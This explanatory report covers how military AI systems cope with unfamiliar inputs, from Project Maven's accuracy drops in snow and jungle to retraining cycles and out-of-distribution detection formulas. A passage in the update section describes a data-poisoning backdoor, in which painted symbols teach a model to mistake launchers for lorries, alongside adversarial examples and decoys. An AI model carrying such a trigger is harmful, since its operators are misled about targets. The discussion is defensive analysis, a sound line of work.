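# How military AI systems handle unexpected inputs and support human-machine teaming

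## What human-machine teams and unexpected inputs are

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find vehicles in drone footage, steer aircraft, draft plans and answer staff officers' questions. Much of this software learned its behaviour from examples, unlike older software, which followed rules written by programmers. It usually works alongside people, who must decide how far to rely on it. A human-machine team consists of people and a machine with some autonomy that must coordinate to complete a shared task. An unexpected input is one that the machine receives in use but its training examples did not cover, such as a type of vehicle nobody had photographed or a view through a muddy lens.

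Military AI takes many forms, four of which meet this problem in different ways. An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "tank". An autonomous vehicle or aircraft works out its surroundings from sensor data, plans a route and steers itself. A planning tool suggests courses of action, which are proposed plans for a military task that staff compare with one another. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a version that the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which software agents would process incoming data and offer commanders such plans. A language model takes in text and produces text, so its user can ask it nearly anything. The four overlap in practice, because a drone often carries a classifier and a planning tool may contain a language model. A decision-support system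 is software that gives a person information, predictions or options and leaves the decision to that person, whichever kind of model it contains.

### How a model learns, and what that leaves open

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. To train an image classifier, developers collect pictures and have people label each one correctly. A training program runs a picture through the model, measures how far the output is from the label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It does this for the whole collection, usually many times. Language models mostly don't need hand labelling at first, because the next word of the text is the right answer. According to the US National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), developers train standard vision models on millions of images and large language models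 on the content of millions of web pages. They then install the trained model in a system, where it processes new data, and retrain it if it doesn't perform as expected.

What training pushes down is an average over the collected examples. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, separates this "empirical risk" from the "true risk". Let ℓ(f(x), y) stand for the penalty when model f gives its answer to input x and the correct answer is y. Then, with n training examples:

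- empirical risk = (1/n) × the sum of ℓ(f(x), y) over those n examples
- true risk = the expected value of ℓ(f(x), y) when x and y come from the true distribution, which nobody knows

Developers can compute a model's error on fresh examples, but they care about its error in the field. To estimate one from the other, they assume that the data in use will come from the same source, in the same mix, as the training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this the "closed-world assumption". A low error on plenty of fresh examples is good evidence of a low error in the field while the assumption holds, but very little evidence when it fails.

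For example, suppose every tank in the training pictures stood on sand and every truck stood on tarmac. A model could learn to tell them apart by the turret or by the colour of the ground. Either method would get every training picture right, so nothing in the training process favours using the turret, and which method the developers' model ends up with is partly luck. The two methods would give different answers only on a picture such as a tank on a road.

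Models can still handle inputs unlike their training data, and often do, sometimes impressively. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a National Academies expert committee, called the weakness on such inputs "brittleness" and judged that AI would remain inadequate in most novel situations "for the foreseeable future". That judgment was based on the software of 2022, and its forecast of capability has proved too pessimistic. But because of how training works, even better models come with no guarantee that they will handle unfamiliar inputs correctly.

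More data narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The National Academies say a training set should be "sound", meaning each example is legitimate, and "complete", meaning the examples together cover everything the system might meet. Completeness is much harder to achieve, because cameras seldom capture rare events, and events that haven't happened yet can only be simulated.

### New conditions, new objects and deception

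The training distribution is the range and mix of data from which a model learned. An input unlike that data is an out-of-distribution (OOD), or unfamiliar, input. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use. It describes a whole stream of inputs, whereas OOD describes a single one.

Sometimes the objects are familiar but the conditions are new. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a system used at night, whose performance will probably drop even though the categories are the same. Researchers call this covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y|X), the probability of each label being correct given the input, stays the same. Weather is one cause, and Hodge and colleagues list others, such as blurred cameras, sensor mountings that loosen and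 vibrate, and a car built for American roads being shipped to Britain. They also mention a software module that reports temperature in Celsius to a system that assumes Fahrenheit, a problem that arises without any change outside the machine.

An object of a kind the model never saw in training is a harder problem, because none of the available answers is right. A classifier that can only answer "truck" or "tank" has to choose one of them when a bicycle goes past. This is called semantic shift, because the set of correct labels has changed. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) note in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that models often put such objects into a known category with a high confidence score, which is meant to show how likely the answer is to be right. They also draw a practical distinction between the two kinds of shift. Engineers mostly want a model to keep giving correct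 answers under new conditions, but it should give no answer when shown a new kind of object.

An adversary can also alter inputs to deceive a model. An adversarial example is an input with changes, often small, chosen because they make the model's output wrong. Yang and colleagues classify these examples as covariate shift, along with changes of visual style. This is formally correct, since a tank with a misleading pattern painted on it is still a tank. But the grouping is less suitable for military users, because an opponent, unlike fog, searches for the classifier's weak points.

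Decoys don't fit this scheme well. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs autonomous weapons, lists decoys, jamming and spoofing among the causes of system failure, along with "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". But a convincing inflatable tank looks just like the tanks in the training pictures, so a check for unfamiliar inputs would not flag it. The input is familiar but the correct label has changed, which is close to what Hodge and colleagues call concept shift.

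### A classifier that is right 90% of the time

The commentary Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming*, by the analyst Julie Obenauer Motley, imagines an operator who hears that her machine teammate is 90% accurate. She might reasonably take this to mean that it will succeed nine times in ten. Suppose, though, that the classifier is right every time in clear weather and wrong every time in poor visibility. Its overall accuracy is then a weighted average:

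accuracy = (share of clear images × 100%) + (share of poor-visibility images × 0%)

If a classifier gets every clear-weather image right and every other image wrong, it scores 90% on a test of 1,000 images, 900 of them taken in clear weather. When a unit takes it somewhere with a wet season, where only 400 in every 1,000 images are clear, its score falls to 40%. The score falls because the mix of weather has changed, even though the classifier's accuracy in each kind of weather is the same.

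The poor-visibility pictures need not be new, either. The testers had 100 of them and the classifier failed on all 100, but combining all the test results into one figure hid those failures. This is distribution shift in which no single input has to be unlike everything that came before, so a system that looked only for strange individual images could miss it.

The errors also cluster. During a week of fog, an operator who has been told that the classifier is 90% accurate gets only wrong labels. If she had separate accuracy figures for clear and foggy days, she could use the classifier on clear days and ignore it on foggy ones. This is a simple form of calibrated trust, which means relying on a machine according to how reliable it is in the current situation.

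The accuracy of real systems seldom differs so sharply between conditions. If the classifier were right 50% of the time in poor visibility, it would score 95% in the test and 70% in the field, a smaller drop that might be harder to notice.

### The operating envelope

One response is to define in advance the system's operating envelope, the conditions in which it is meant to work and testers have tried it. Engineers of self-driving cars call this the operational design domain. If the weather-dependent classifier's envelope excluded poor visibility, its score within the envelope would be 100% instead of a misleading 90%, provided that a person or another system checks the visibility and enforces the limit.

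People define the envelope in terms of rain, speed, altitude or type of target, but what the model has learned depends on the data and the training, so the two may not match. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic sign detector on a car for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the envelope, so the detector isn't required to read it. A rare European sign lies inside the envelope, but the model may not have learned it if only a handful of training images show it. The model can also misread a sign that the training data cover adequately, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and those settings work less well for that sign.

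An operator can keep strictly to the stated operating conditions and still give the machine an unfamiliar input. Keeping to those conditions avoids the known dangers but does less about gaps the developers have not found. Such conditions are also hard to define for a language model, because its inputs are whatever its users type, and a limit such as "visibility above two kilometres" has no obvious equivalent for questions.

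### Teammate or tool

Researchers disagree about when a machine stops being equipment and becomes a teammate. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) compares two machines that a pilot might trust with their life. An autopilot makes sophisticated decisions, but the pilot sets a heading and an altitude and thinks no more about it, much like someone picking a floor in a lift. The same pilot would probably recoil at flying a dangerous mission with a drone instead of a trusted human wingman. The paper, whose first author works at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, treats this as a real difference in kind. It sets five requirements for a human-autonomy team. The machine must have the capability and authority to act on its own, it must communicate, and its communication must let the person understand its intent. The human and machine must also share an understanding of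 the task and of each other's strengths and weaknesses, and each must depend on the other's work.

Other writers draw the line between tools and teammates differently. Brookings counts airline autopilots as early human-machine teaming, whereas Lyons and colleagues use the autopilot as their example of a tool. Brookings also cites the US Navy's MAGIC CARPET, which helps pilots land on aircraft carriers. The pilot holds the flight path while the computer makes hundreds of small adjustments, which reduces the pilot's own corrections to fewer than ten. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* reserves "teaming" for collaboration that is as interdependent as possible and includes social bonding. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) treats teaming partly as a goal, holding that as AI advances, machines "must act as effective teammates rather than mere tools".

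In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) reviewed 53 papers that described their own experiments as human-AI teaming. They found at least five distinct types of team and question whether findings from one type apply to another. The usual set-up was one person and one AI system, most often playing a game. In 18 of the 54 studies, the person accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation and made the final decision, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary decision support. Only seven papers dealt with aviation, military or space tasks. To interpret a claim that "teams" do better or worse with a certain design, readers need to know what the people and the machine did.

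Some authors compare AI to an animal instead. A speaker told the National Academies committee to think of AI as "a teammate of a different species" and compared working with it to interacting with a pet. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), which focuses on defence, develops the idea into a model of soldiers as handlers, but acknowledges that parts of the animal analogy must be dropped to fit machines. The analogy is attractive for opaque software because a dog handler cannot inspect the dog's reasoning either, and learns what the dog can and cannot do through training and long familiarity.

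Of the five elements that Lyons and colleagues propose, mutual dependence is probably the most usable, because an observer can check it by looking at the task. Agency is harder to establish. Lyons and colleagues say the difference between automation and autonomy depends on the observer, and in a survey they describe, about a third of workers called the intelligent technology they used a teammate. A definition based on a shared task and coordination does not require deciding what the machine really is, but it includes some equipment that Lyons and colleagues would call a tool.

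Calling a machine a teammate can mislead its operator when something unexpected happens. People expect a human teammate to speak up when unsure what to do. A classifier gives no such warning unless engineers have built in a way to detect unfamiliar inputs and a way to signal them, so an operator who thinks of it as a colleague may wait for an alert that it cannot give.

### How much the operator decides

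Whatever one calls the machine, somebody has to settle which of its actions need a person's consent. An operator may approve each action, supervise with the power to stop it, or set the task in advance and leave the machine to carry it out. The US directive defines three categories of weapon along roughly these lines, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches them to the common phrases about a human and a "loop":

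- A semi-autonomous weapon ("human in the loop") engages only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon ("human on the loop") selects and engages targets itself, while an operator can step in and halt it.
- An autonomous weapon with no such supervision ("human out of the loop") can, once switched on, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

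This wording dates from January 2023. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, so later versions may differ. The directive covers only weapons, but the same choice arises with unarmed systems. For example, a staff officer can read and approve each plan from a planning tool, or supervise the tool and let it reroute supply trucks unless somebody objects.

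The categories describe how people use a machine as much as what it can do. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril markets the drone as having an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts the operator "in the loop".

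A human "in the loop" can also have less control than the phrase suggests. The Department of Defense counts some homing missiles that lock on to a target after launch as semi-autonomous. The operator picks the target, fires, and relies on tactics and procedures to make it likely that nothing else will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. If a bus drives into that view in the meantime, the operator approved the launch too early to account for it.

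The amount of human involvement therefore affects who could notice an unexpected input, and when. Someone who approves each action can, at least in principle, look at every case. A supervisor has to spot the problem and react before the machine acts, and someone who only set the task had to foresee it. Just Security describes a hard case of this last kind, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a specific formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones are allowed to hunt them one by one. The images may all be familiar and the labels correct, but the situation is no longer the one the commander approved. Unless the swarm can report back, nobody who could reconsider the attack will know.

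## How battlefield data differ from training data, and how models are updated

In the swarm example, the tanks moved but still looked like tanks. Many of the failures that armed forces have described in public began when the images changed, because the ground was a different colour, the camera pointed down from a new angle, or the enemy had thrown a net over the vehicle. Developers usually respond by gathering new examples and retraining the model. How well that works depends on how fast they can do it and what the new examples contain.

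### Terrain, snow and sea spray

Project Maven probably has the longest public record of such failures. The Pentagon launched it in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and it grew into the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines many kinds of intelligence and helps staff choose targets. Most of the figures became public through journalists. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, gave some in an interview with The Wire China, and *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of her book, includes others. UAS Vision has an account of the first field trial. The Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* repeats figures that Bloomberg published in 2024.

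| Setting | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, first field trial, 2017 | about 60% of objects correct, then about 80% after just over a week of software updates | UAS Vision |
| Afghanistan | 70% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | detection scores of 10 to 30% | The Wire China |
| Tanks, 2024 figures | Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow; soldiers 84% | Kyiv Independent |

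The rows don't all measure the same thing. Some cover any object and one covers only tanks, and a "detection score" may not be a simple percentage of correct answers. But the falls in the Philippines and Ukraine are probably too large to be explained by differences in definition. In Ukraine, the project's staff brought in satellites, collected fresh images of Russian tanks and had the software suppliers retrain their models. The scores then began to recover.

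Maven's early video came from places such as Somalia, Iraq and Afghanistan, because US drones were flying there. A detector trained on desert footage may rely on the contrast between a person and pale ground, which is missing in Philippine jungle. Snow also changes the background and covers parts of vehicles. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) states that a model with no training data from below-freezing weather will not be accurate in it. This is too strong as a general rule, since models sometimes cope well with new conditions, but it fits what happened to Maven.

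Unfamiliar terrain can make a model miss real objects and report ones that aren't there. In 2017 and 2018, Maven's software labelled clouds as flying school buses, trees as people and rocks as buildings. Engineers measure the two kinds of error separately, using recall, the share of real objects that a model finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are correct. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it went into use in Ukraine. If each square kilometre held one real vehicle and the software always found it, recall would be 100%, but precision would be about 9%, because only one detection in eleven would be correct.

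Manson said the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no baseline for humans. The team also argued that comparing Maven with soldiers was unfair, since software can scan far more territory than any analyst and pass what it finds to a person for checking. That defence is reasonable as long as the person doesn't spend too much time dismissing false detections. The 30% figure for snow also lacks a human baseline, so it doesn't show how far Maven fell behind soldiers looking at the same images. Air Force Times, citing the same Bloomberg report in 2026, applied the 60% and 84% figures to objects in general and put Maven below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

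Later press reports are more encouraging but harder to compare. Ukraine's defence ministry said in 2025 that its Avengers software could identify about 70% of enemy equipment in video streams and detect an object in 2.2 seconds, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* The 70% figure appears to measure recall, which does not account for false alarms. A large American effort to photograph Chinese vessels began in 2023. Manson said the resulting software was eventually good enough to show the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that it could recognise a Chinese destroyer, but that accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be". One cause is that some of the vessels supplying the video have a single camera, and a drop of sea spray on the lens can interrupt tracking.

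### A new camera or a new angle

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant, then from another sensor used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" while its confidence was 90%.

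Subtracting accuracy from confidence gives a rough measure of the problem:

overconfidence = 90% − 25% = 65 percentage points

A user who trusted the confidence scores would expect 10 wrong answers in every 100 but would get 75. Simpson found this overconfidence more worrying than the low accuracy, and blamed the people who had supplied the wrong training data. A model learns to produce its confidence scores from the same examples as its answers, so a gap in the examples can make both unreliable.

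The case is famous, but it is weak evidence. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, which is more than the "subtle tweak" Defense One described, so nobody can tell from the test which of them reduced the accuracy. Defense One's article also doesn't say how many images were used. Air Force Times later wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", which makes an experiment sound like a fielded weapon. The case does show that a model can lose most of its accuracy without a matching drop in its confidence.

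Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy aviator quoted in Defense One, traces brittleness to training data with too much from one vantage point and too little from others. Military archives are likely to have this imbalance. An air force may hold years of overhead imagery but almost no side views, because it had no use for them at the time.

Early in Russia's full-scale invasion, the Ukrainian volunteers who became the Avengers team trained models on footage from fixed cameras along major roads. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that the cameras and models became much less useful after Russian forces withdrew from the north and stopped driving freely along those roads. The team switched to drone footage, in which the viewing angle, resolution and size of objects all varied. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the report,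 told Breaking Defense that images from a high reconnaissance drone may not suit a low-flying attack drone, and that the type of camera also matters (*Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*, 2025).

Height also affects navigation. Skydio's X10D drone can navigate without satellite signals by tracking visual features on the ground, but at first this worked only below 30 metres because the view from higher up had too few features to track. The company raised the limit to 300 metres by improving its geometric methods and training on a large amount of its own flight data.

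Data can change gradually as dirt builds up on a sensor or the landscape in satellite images changes over months. An update to the sensor's software can also shift the data, even if no one changes the model. The National Academies call detecting such shifts a major challenge. These shifts lower performance a little at a time, so there may be no single failure that prompts anyone to retrain the model.

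### Altered and disguised equipment

Battlefield data can differ from training data because the object has changed, even when the camera and weather are familiar. In Ukraine, Maven's models could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were useless for battle damage assessment (checking whether an attack worked). A commander who relied on them could have ordered a second strike on a tank that was already destroyed.

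New weapons cause the same problem for acoustic models. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, identifies drones, helicopters and cruise missiles by their sound. If a new type of drone sounds unlike anything in the training recordings, the team has to collect new data before the software can recognise it.

An enemy can also change an object's appearance on purpose. Russian crews have painted vehicles with high-contrast zebra stripes, which experts say are meant to confuse models trained on standard shapes and camouflage, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). Ordinary camouflage may be the bigger problem. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets "because they are all still camouflaged". He thought it would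 do better in a massive offensive against targets in the open. This is one manufacturer's estimate, though he has a commercial reason to give a higher number.

The CSIS report credits AI with countering decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but it also lists inflatable tanks and advanced camouflage among the most pressing problems for automatic recognition. Both can be true at different times. A model trained on last month's camouflage nets may detect equipment under them better than a tired soldier does, and then fail on this month's nets. CSIS says recognition models need continuous real-world data because adversaries keep refining their methods. More data helps less against a decoy that looks just like the real thing, and a thermal camera or a second viewing angle may help more.

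Most of Ukraine's AI-guided drones avoid part of the difficulty because their software has a narrower job. A person picks the target, and the software steers the drone over the last 100 to 1,000 metres. Bondar estimates that this raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. Much of that gain comes from the drone's ability to continue when jamming cuts the radio link. It also helps that following something a person has already recognised is easier than recognising it.

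### Simulated pictures and old records

Developers of driverless cars can fill gaps in their data by driving around with cameras. Pictures of Russian or Chinese surface-to-air missiles from every angle are much harder to get, so military researchers increasingly use synthetic training data. Defense One describes this as pictures or video that software generates from real examples.

The weakness is that a simulator includes only what its makers put in. A real launcher has mud on it, dents, and a crew's washing hung from the rail, and a real sensor adds its own noise. A model trained on clean simulated images can come to depend on regularities that exist only in the simulator, such as unnaturally sharp edges. Real images then affect it much as a new sensor would. A test on further simulated images won't expose the problem, because they share the same regularities. Developers need to compare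 two scores:

simulation gap = accuracy on unseen simulated images − accuracy on real images

Suppose a model scores 95% on simulated launchers and 60% on real ones. With only 50 real test images, sampling error alone would give the 60% score a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 74%. The uncertainty would be larger if all 50 images showed the same two launchers. Developers who turn to simulation because they lack real images therefore also have trouble measuring how well the simulation worked.

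Recognition models cannot prevent errors caused by outdated databases. A model may correctly label a building in a current satellite image while the target database still lists the building under its former use, as preliminary findings suggest happened before the 2026 US strike on a school at Minab in Iran. Someone has to correct the database record, because retraining the model would not change it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that MARS, the automated replacement for the American target database, is years behind schedule, and that the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

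### How an update works

The usual remedy for the other causes of shift is to collect examples from the field, label them, retrain the model, test it again and send out the new version.

Armed forces film a great deal, but the recordings often aren't kept. When Maven's staff tried to build a model to find submarines, they learned that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. Older drone video was stored in cupboards, in a form that the project's systems couldn't read. The most useful examples are the ones the model got wrong, but these are hard to find. A tank that the model missed produces no alert, so somebody has to go back over footage in which the software found nothing. Ukraine has the advantage of volume, with more than 50,000 video streams a month from unmanned systems along the front.

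People then have to label what they see. Training a single Maven algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. The project first used volunteers from the armed services, who labelled inconsistently and sometimes wrote expletives on the pictures in frustration. It then moved to commercial firms, with mixed results, and the US agency that oversees part of the project now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. The Avengers team also relied on volunteers but gave them written standards on matters such as resolution and season. This produced one large dataset that developers can filter for a particular purpose.

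Ukrainian developers mostly favour small models over one large one. They start from free, publicly available models and retrain them on images that match a particular drone, camera or altitude, and sometimes a particular sector of the front. Bondar reports that small models are cheaper and quicker to update, and that they have been more accurate on drone footage than a single comprehensive model.

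Restricted access to data can slow model updates. Ukraine lets companies train models on government computers without taking the images away. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) describes the launch of the Dataroom, a secure environment that extended this arrangement in January 2026. In September the British government gained access to a related platform, Avengers AI Labs, for up to a dozen companies. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) puts the platform's collection at more than 5 million labelled frames, which Ukraine releases after a delay to protect soldiers still fighting. The delay is sensible, but it means that developers get images of the newest camouflage late. The frames also all come from Ukraine, and Maven's experience in the Philippines suggests that a model trained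 on them may perform poorly in the Pacific.

Before release, developers test the retrained model on images that were not used in training. The Avengers team keeps a separate set for this, which includes images of a given tank with different paint, camouflage, bushes and anti-drone nets. Redeployment can then be quick if the system accepts remote updates, as all of Zvook's listening stations do, but someone has to plug in a drone that can't receive updates over the air.

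### How fast updates have become

Zvook's team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new drone, according to CSIS. Training and the remote update take additional time. In Maven's 2017 trial, performance improved from 60% to 80% in about the same time. Maven's models for Ukraine took longer to recover, though Manson doesn't say how long.

In April 2026 the US Navy awarded Domino Data Lab a contract worth up to $99.7 million to expand its work on software that retrains the mine-detection models in underwater drones. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026, Reuters) reports that updating the models to recognise a new mine used to take up to six months, and that Domino says it now takes days. Domino's own *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* gives different figures, with retraining falling from 12 months to 6 days and deployment to the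 drones from 6 months to 6 days. The company attributes the change to separating software updates from the hardware maintenance schedule. This is plausible, since waiting for a drone to be serviced is a delay unrelated to machine learning. But the figures come from the vendor, and they measure only speed, so they don't show how many mines the faster models find. Domino's chief operating officer said the Navy "could be ready in a week" to move drones from Russian mines in the Baltic to Iranian ones in the Strait of Hormuz, which describes a capability rather than something the Navy is reported to have done.

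Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators that on the first day of the 2026 operations against Iran, a small team began using AI tools to warn aircrews of threats. The tools converted top secret intelligence to a lower classification and delivered it to cockpits in two to three seconds, a task that had taken people 20 to 30 minutes. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports Conley's view that this saved many aircraft. Conley described new software built around available tools and did not mention retraining a model, so the case shows how quickly a unit can change what its crews see but is weak evidence about the speed of model updates. A tool that a unit assembles on the first day of a war has also had very little testing.

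Even with a one-week update cycle, the old model stays in use for a week after conditions change. Manson made this point about the opening days of a conflict, when commanders most want speed and have the least data on what the enemy has brought.

### What can go wrong with an update

Retraining can make a model worse at tasks it used to do well. If the new examples all show snow, training can overwrite the settings that made the model work in the desert. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers usually guard against it by mixing old examples, which they must have kept, with the new ones and by testing the model under the old conditions too. None of the Maven figures above shows how a model retrained for Ukraine would then have performed in Afghanistan. Using separate small models avoids the problem, because the snow model doesn't need to work in the desert if a desert model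 still exists. However, someone has to keep track of the models and choose the right one. Maven's staff cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

Wrong labels introduce errors into training and also make test scores misleading. If 5% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect model will score 95%, and a model that has learned the labellers' usual mistakes may score higher. Battlefield footage is especially prone to mislabelling. If a labeller mistakes an inflatable tank for a real one, the next version of the model will be trained to classify such inflatables as tanks.

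An enemy can try to cause errors like these deliberately. The National Academies warn that when developers retrain a model after deployment, an adversary may manipulate the training data, and can do so through camouflage and deception in the field without hacking into any computer. A "backdoor" attack is the hardest kind to spot because it can leave every label correct. Suppose an army paints the same small symbol on hundreds of its supply lorries and lets drones film them. Labellers correctly mark each one "lorry", and the model learns to associate the symbol with lorries. The army later paints the symbol on its missile launchers so that the model will mistake them for lorries. Testers can't try every symbol, so the National Academies recommend making the data hard to tamper with and monitoring the model's performance in use. Open sources are more exposed to tampering than a closed archive,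 and Ukrainian volunteers collect some of their pictures of Russian vehicles from Telegram.

Operators' knowledge of a model may also be out of date. A dog handler's knowledge stays useful because the dog changes slowly, but a software update can change a machine's strengths and weaknesses overnight. Suppose the classifier from the Brookings example, which is always right in clear weather and always wrong in poor visibility, is given 1,000 images, half of them foggy. Knowing this pattern, its operator accepts its labels for the clear images and labels the foggy ones herself, getting 80% of those right. Together they label 500 + 400 = 900 images correctly. An update then makes the classifier 90% accurate in clear weather and 95% accurate in fog, so on its own it gets 925 images right instead of 500. If nobody tells the operator what has changed, she still accepts every label for the clear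 images (450 right) and ignores the classifier in fog (400 right), and the team's total falls to 850.

### Frozen models and models that learn in use

A frozen model's parameters don't change after release, so the same input generally produces the same output and test results still apply in the field. But the model can't adapt. A model that learns in use keeps adjusting its parameters as data arrive, which in principle would let a drone get used to snow during its first winter patrol.

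The main obstacle to a drone learning on the battlefield is the lack of correct answers to learn from. When developers retrain a model, they use new images that people have labelled. A drone that learns by itself has to rely on some substitute for those labels. If it treats its own confident outputs as correct, a model like the one in the 2021 Air Force test would train on its mistakes. An enemy could also feed it misleading examples, with no labeller to notice them. Copies of the same model would begin to behave differently as they learned from different data, so an operator's experience with one drone might not apply to the next.

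In public accounts, people still update the models. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from June 2025, found that drones with machine learning needed human operators to modify and train their models for new or complex environments. CSIS describes how reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts itself based on the results of its actions, could let drones learn from each operation, but adds that the systems in use in Ukraine were limited to basic recognition and tracking. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Russian companies that sell to both civilian and military customers continuously retrain their models on data from civilian and security uses. This appears to mean that the companies retrain the models often, and each drone runs a fixed version until it receives the next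 one.

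## Detecting an unfamiliar input

Until a drone receives its next update, a detector can at least warn that an image looks unfamiliar. A detector is a calculation that runs alongside the model and checks whether the input resembles the training data, without having to identify the input correctly. This check is easy for a photograph of a teapot but hard for a tank of a slightly different type from those in the training data.

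### A score and a threshold

A formula turns each input into a single number, the score, and the software compares that number with a fixed threshold. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, writes the rule like this, where x is the input, s(x) is its score and λ is the threshold:

- s(x) < λ: treat x as familiar
- s(x) ≥ λ: flag x as unfamiliar

Some scores run the other way, so that low values mean unfamiliar, and the signs flip.

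To set the threshold, developers score a set of familiar inputs and pick the value that lets a chosen share of them through. *MM++* (2026), a paper on image detectors, uses the common choice of 95%, which means that one familiar input in twenty will raise a false alarm. This method needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs, which is useful because nobody can collect a representative set of them. Developers could instead train a detector on examples of unfamiliar objects, but Valdenegro-Toro advises this only where they know which objects to expect, since such detectors tend to fail on others.

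### What the score can measure

In most image classifiers, a long series of layers turns the picture into a list of numbers, called its features, and a last layer turns the features into one raw score per label, called a logit. Below, z stands for the features and aᵢ for the logit of label i.

The oldest of the common scores is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to one:

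- pᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / (the sum of exp(aⱼ) over all labels j)
- score = the largest pᵢ, with low values meaning unfamiliar

A check that flags inputs when the classifier's highest probability is low will catch those that leave two labels close together, such as a vehicle half hidden by smoke. But because the probabilities must add up to one, the classifier can give a bicycle a 95% probability of being a truck if its wheels raise the truck logit and nothing raises the other label's logit. The check also flags familiar images that are ambiguous.

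The energy score, from 2020, uses the overall size of the logits:

- E(x) = −T × log(the sum of exp(aⱼ/T) over all labels j)

T is a setting called temperature, normally 1 here. Suppose the truck and tank logits are 2 and 0 for one picture, and 12 and 10 for another. The softmax probability of "truck" is 88% for both, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, but the energies are about −2.1 and −12.1. Familiar pictures tend to produce larger logits and so lower energy, which means the first picture is more likely to be unfamiliar. (Valdenegro-Toro gives the opposite direction, which doesn't fit the minus sign.) An unfamiliar object that produces a large logit will still go undetected.

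Other scores skip the last layer and measure distance between features. The Mahalanobis distance, which researchers brought to this problem in 2018, compares an input with the average of each class:

- M(x) = the smallest value, over all labels i, of (z − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the average feature list of the training images with label i. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together, and Σ⁻¹ is its inverse. The raised T means the list is laid out as a row, so the multiplication gives one number. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared number of standard deviations from the average. If trucks average 10 on some feature with a standard deviation of 2, an input at 16 scores ((16 − 10)/2)² = 9. The score can catch an input far from every class even when the softmax probability is high. It works less well when the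 feature lists of a class form an odd shape. For example, trucks seen from the front and from the side might form two separate clumps, with their average in the empty space between them.

Nearest-neighbour distance, from 2022, avoids that problem by dropping the averages:

- d(x) = the distance from z to the k-th closest feature list in a stored reference set, after scaling every list to length 1

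The developers choose k, often from 1 to 100. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but the system has to store the reference set and search it.

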